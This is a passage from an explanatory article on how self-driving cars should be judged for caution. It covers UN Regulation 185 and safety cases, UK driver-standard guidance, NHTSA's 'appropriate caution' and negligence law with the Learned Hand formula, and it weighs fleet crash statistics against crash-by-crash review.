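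In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave participating countries six months, until the end of January 2027, to object to Regulation 185. It will be adopted and enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object. UN News (2026) expected the new regulation to enter into force in about a month, which was too early for Regulation 185. Bennett Jones points out that the global technical regulation has no legal force in a country such as Canada until that country puts it into its own law.

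The new rules also use the competent and careful driver as a standard, but they rely less on fixed tests. They depend more on how a manufacturer manages safety, on its *safety case* and on monitoring after release, according to UN session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Consumer Reports (2026) noted that the draft covers ordinary driving as well as critical situations and failures. In principle, therefore, the manufacturer has to justify how fast its car passes a row of parked vehicles.

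Whether a car is judged careful enough depends heavily on how the manufacturer interprets the standard. In May 2026, the UK proposed guidance that would let manufacturers use either a reference driver or a set of behaviours, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). Another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs adds that "no single approach is presumed better". A manufacturer could then defend its car by comparing it with a reference driver who does nothing until the child appears, and an assessor would have to notice that early caution was missing. The guidance was on the agenda for a UN session on 16 to 20 November 2026.

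According to GlobalAutoRegs, one proposal for the guidance would name children and animals in or beside the road as objects relevant to safety, because they can't be expected to respond predictably to vehicles or traffic rules. That would make it harder for a manufacturer to assume that a child will notice the car and stop, as Mobileye's rules do for a visible pedestrian. But the car would still have to infer that a child might be behind a van.

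Consumer Reports supports the idea of a human benchmark but considers it insufficient without objective criteria. It also wants independent experts to check safety cases, so that manufacturers don't judge their cars alone. In its 2024 survey of American adults, 79% supported a "vision test" for self-driving cars to show that they detect and respond to people and objects as well as a human driver would. Such a test would be useful, but if it covered only what is in view, a car could pass by detecting the ball and steering around it, without anticipating that a child might follow.

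### Appropriate caution and negligence

American regulators mostly act after cars are on the road. Consumer Reports explains that manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and that NHTSA decides whether a vehicle poses an "unreasonable risk" mainly when it investigates defects or violations of its standards. After the Santa Monica collision, NHTSA raised the question of "appropriate caution", which covers how the car drove before the child appeared. But it raised the question in a single investigation, and has not published a speed or a test that would answer it for other companies.

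Koopman proposes using negligence law, which courts already apply to human drivers. Broadly, an injured person has to show that the driver owed them a duty of care, that the driver failed to meet it, and that this caused their injury. Koopman would compare the computer driver with a careful and competent person who adjusts to the risks of the setting.

Lawyers sometimes describe negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand. A person is negligent if they leave out a precaution for which:

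burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the harm

In the earlier, invented example of parked cars, slowing down only for balls added 25 minutes of delay for each collision prevented. Hitting a child is obviously worse than that delay, so by the formula a driver who ignores a ball is negligent. Slowing at every gap added about 14 months of delay for each collision prevented, so a jury might reasonably excuse a driver who passed an ordinary gap at 25 mph. Outside a school at drop-off time, a child is more likely to appear, so the case for slowing down is stronger.

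Courts don't have to apply the formula mechanically, and jurors rarely have such numbers. Still, it applies equally to a person and a machine.

Negligence has disadvantages as a safety standard. A court applies it only after somebody has been hurt, so a car could repeatedly fail to slow for balls in the road without legal consequences until it injured someone. Causation can also be hard to prove, although the estimates above suggest that starting 1 mph slower might have prevented the Santa Monica collision. Companies also hold most of the evidence. Koopman complains that Zoox has not released video of its collision with an opening car door, so outsiders may never know whether the car had any warning.

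| Yardstick | Does it cover conduct before a conflict? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Careful and competent driver (UK) | Yes, including potential hazards | No measure of how much caution is enough |
| Original driver models in Regulation 157 | No, although the regulation's distance rule does | They respond only once danger is apparent |
| New UN rules | Yes, in principle | The manufacturer chooses how to apply the standard |
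| "Appropriate caution" (NHTSA) | Yes | It has no published pass mark |
| Negligence (Koopman) | Yes | It applies only after an injury |

### Overall crash rates or individual crashes

People who judge self-driving cars by overall crash rates have a strong argument. In the earlier example, self-driving cars hit eight pedestrians over a distance in which human drivers would have hit 100. Suppose a careful person would have avoided three of the eight. If a regulator banned the cars because of those three crashes, and people drove the same distance instead, they would hit 92 more pedestrians than the cars did. A regulator who looks only at individual crashes will tend to overlook the crashes that self-driving cars prevent.

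The British consultation paper cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that found 92% fewer injury claims, a result consistent with Waymo's own crash comparisons. The department cautions that the findings come from one operator and may not apply to others or to Britain.

These comparisons mostly use ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The careful and competent driver is a higher standard, as the department recognises. A fleet could therefore do much better than the average driver and still be less careful than the law expects each driver to be.

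The best argument for judging crash by crash is that society already judges human drivers this way. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child cannot use 30 years of safe driving as an excuse. Koopman argues that claims of statistical safety will not win public acceptance for self-driving cars unless the cars also compare well with a human driver in each crash.

A good average can also hide a higher risk to one group. A fleet could prevent hundreds of crashes caused by drunk drivers while putting more children at risk outside schools, and its overall record would still improve. Under the British draft principles, self-driving cars should not disproportionately increase the risk to any group of road users. Koopman suggests that Waymo's cars may be about ten times worse than human drivers around school buses. He doesn't give the calculation in that article, so the figure is only a rough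 claim, but a fleet could have a poor record around school buses and still have an excellent one overall.

A recording of a single crash can reveal a fault that engineers could fix within weeks, whereas a fleet needs hundreds of millions of miles to establish its rate of deaths. But hindsight can distort how people judge a crash. Once they know that a child was behind an SUV, the warning signs look much clearer than they did to a driver who had passed a hundred similar vehicles that morning. A fair reviewer would also look at how the car behaved on streets where nobody ran out.

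Overall crash rates are a better guide than individual crashes to whether a fleet should be on the road at all, provided regulators also receive the mileage, which Consumer Reports wants companies to disclose. Individual crashes are more useful for deciding whether a company should change its cars or compensate somebody. The British system would use both, with annual reports on the whole fleet and a list of behaviours that officials could use to assess a particular collision.

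When a fleet with a good record has a crash that a careful driver would have avoided, a regulator has options between excusing the crash and banning the fleet. It can order the company to fix the problem, or keep the cars away from schools at drop-off time until the company has tested a fix.

To judge the crash itself, investigators need to know which parts of the scene affected the car's speed. In the Santa Monica case, Waymo could rerun the approach first without the queue of vehicles, then with the queue but without the school's surroundings. If the software still chose 17 mph both times, neither the queue nor the school had made it more cautious.
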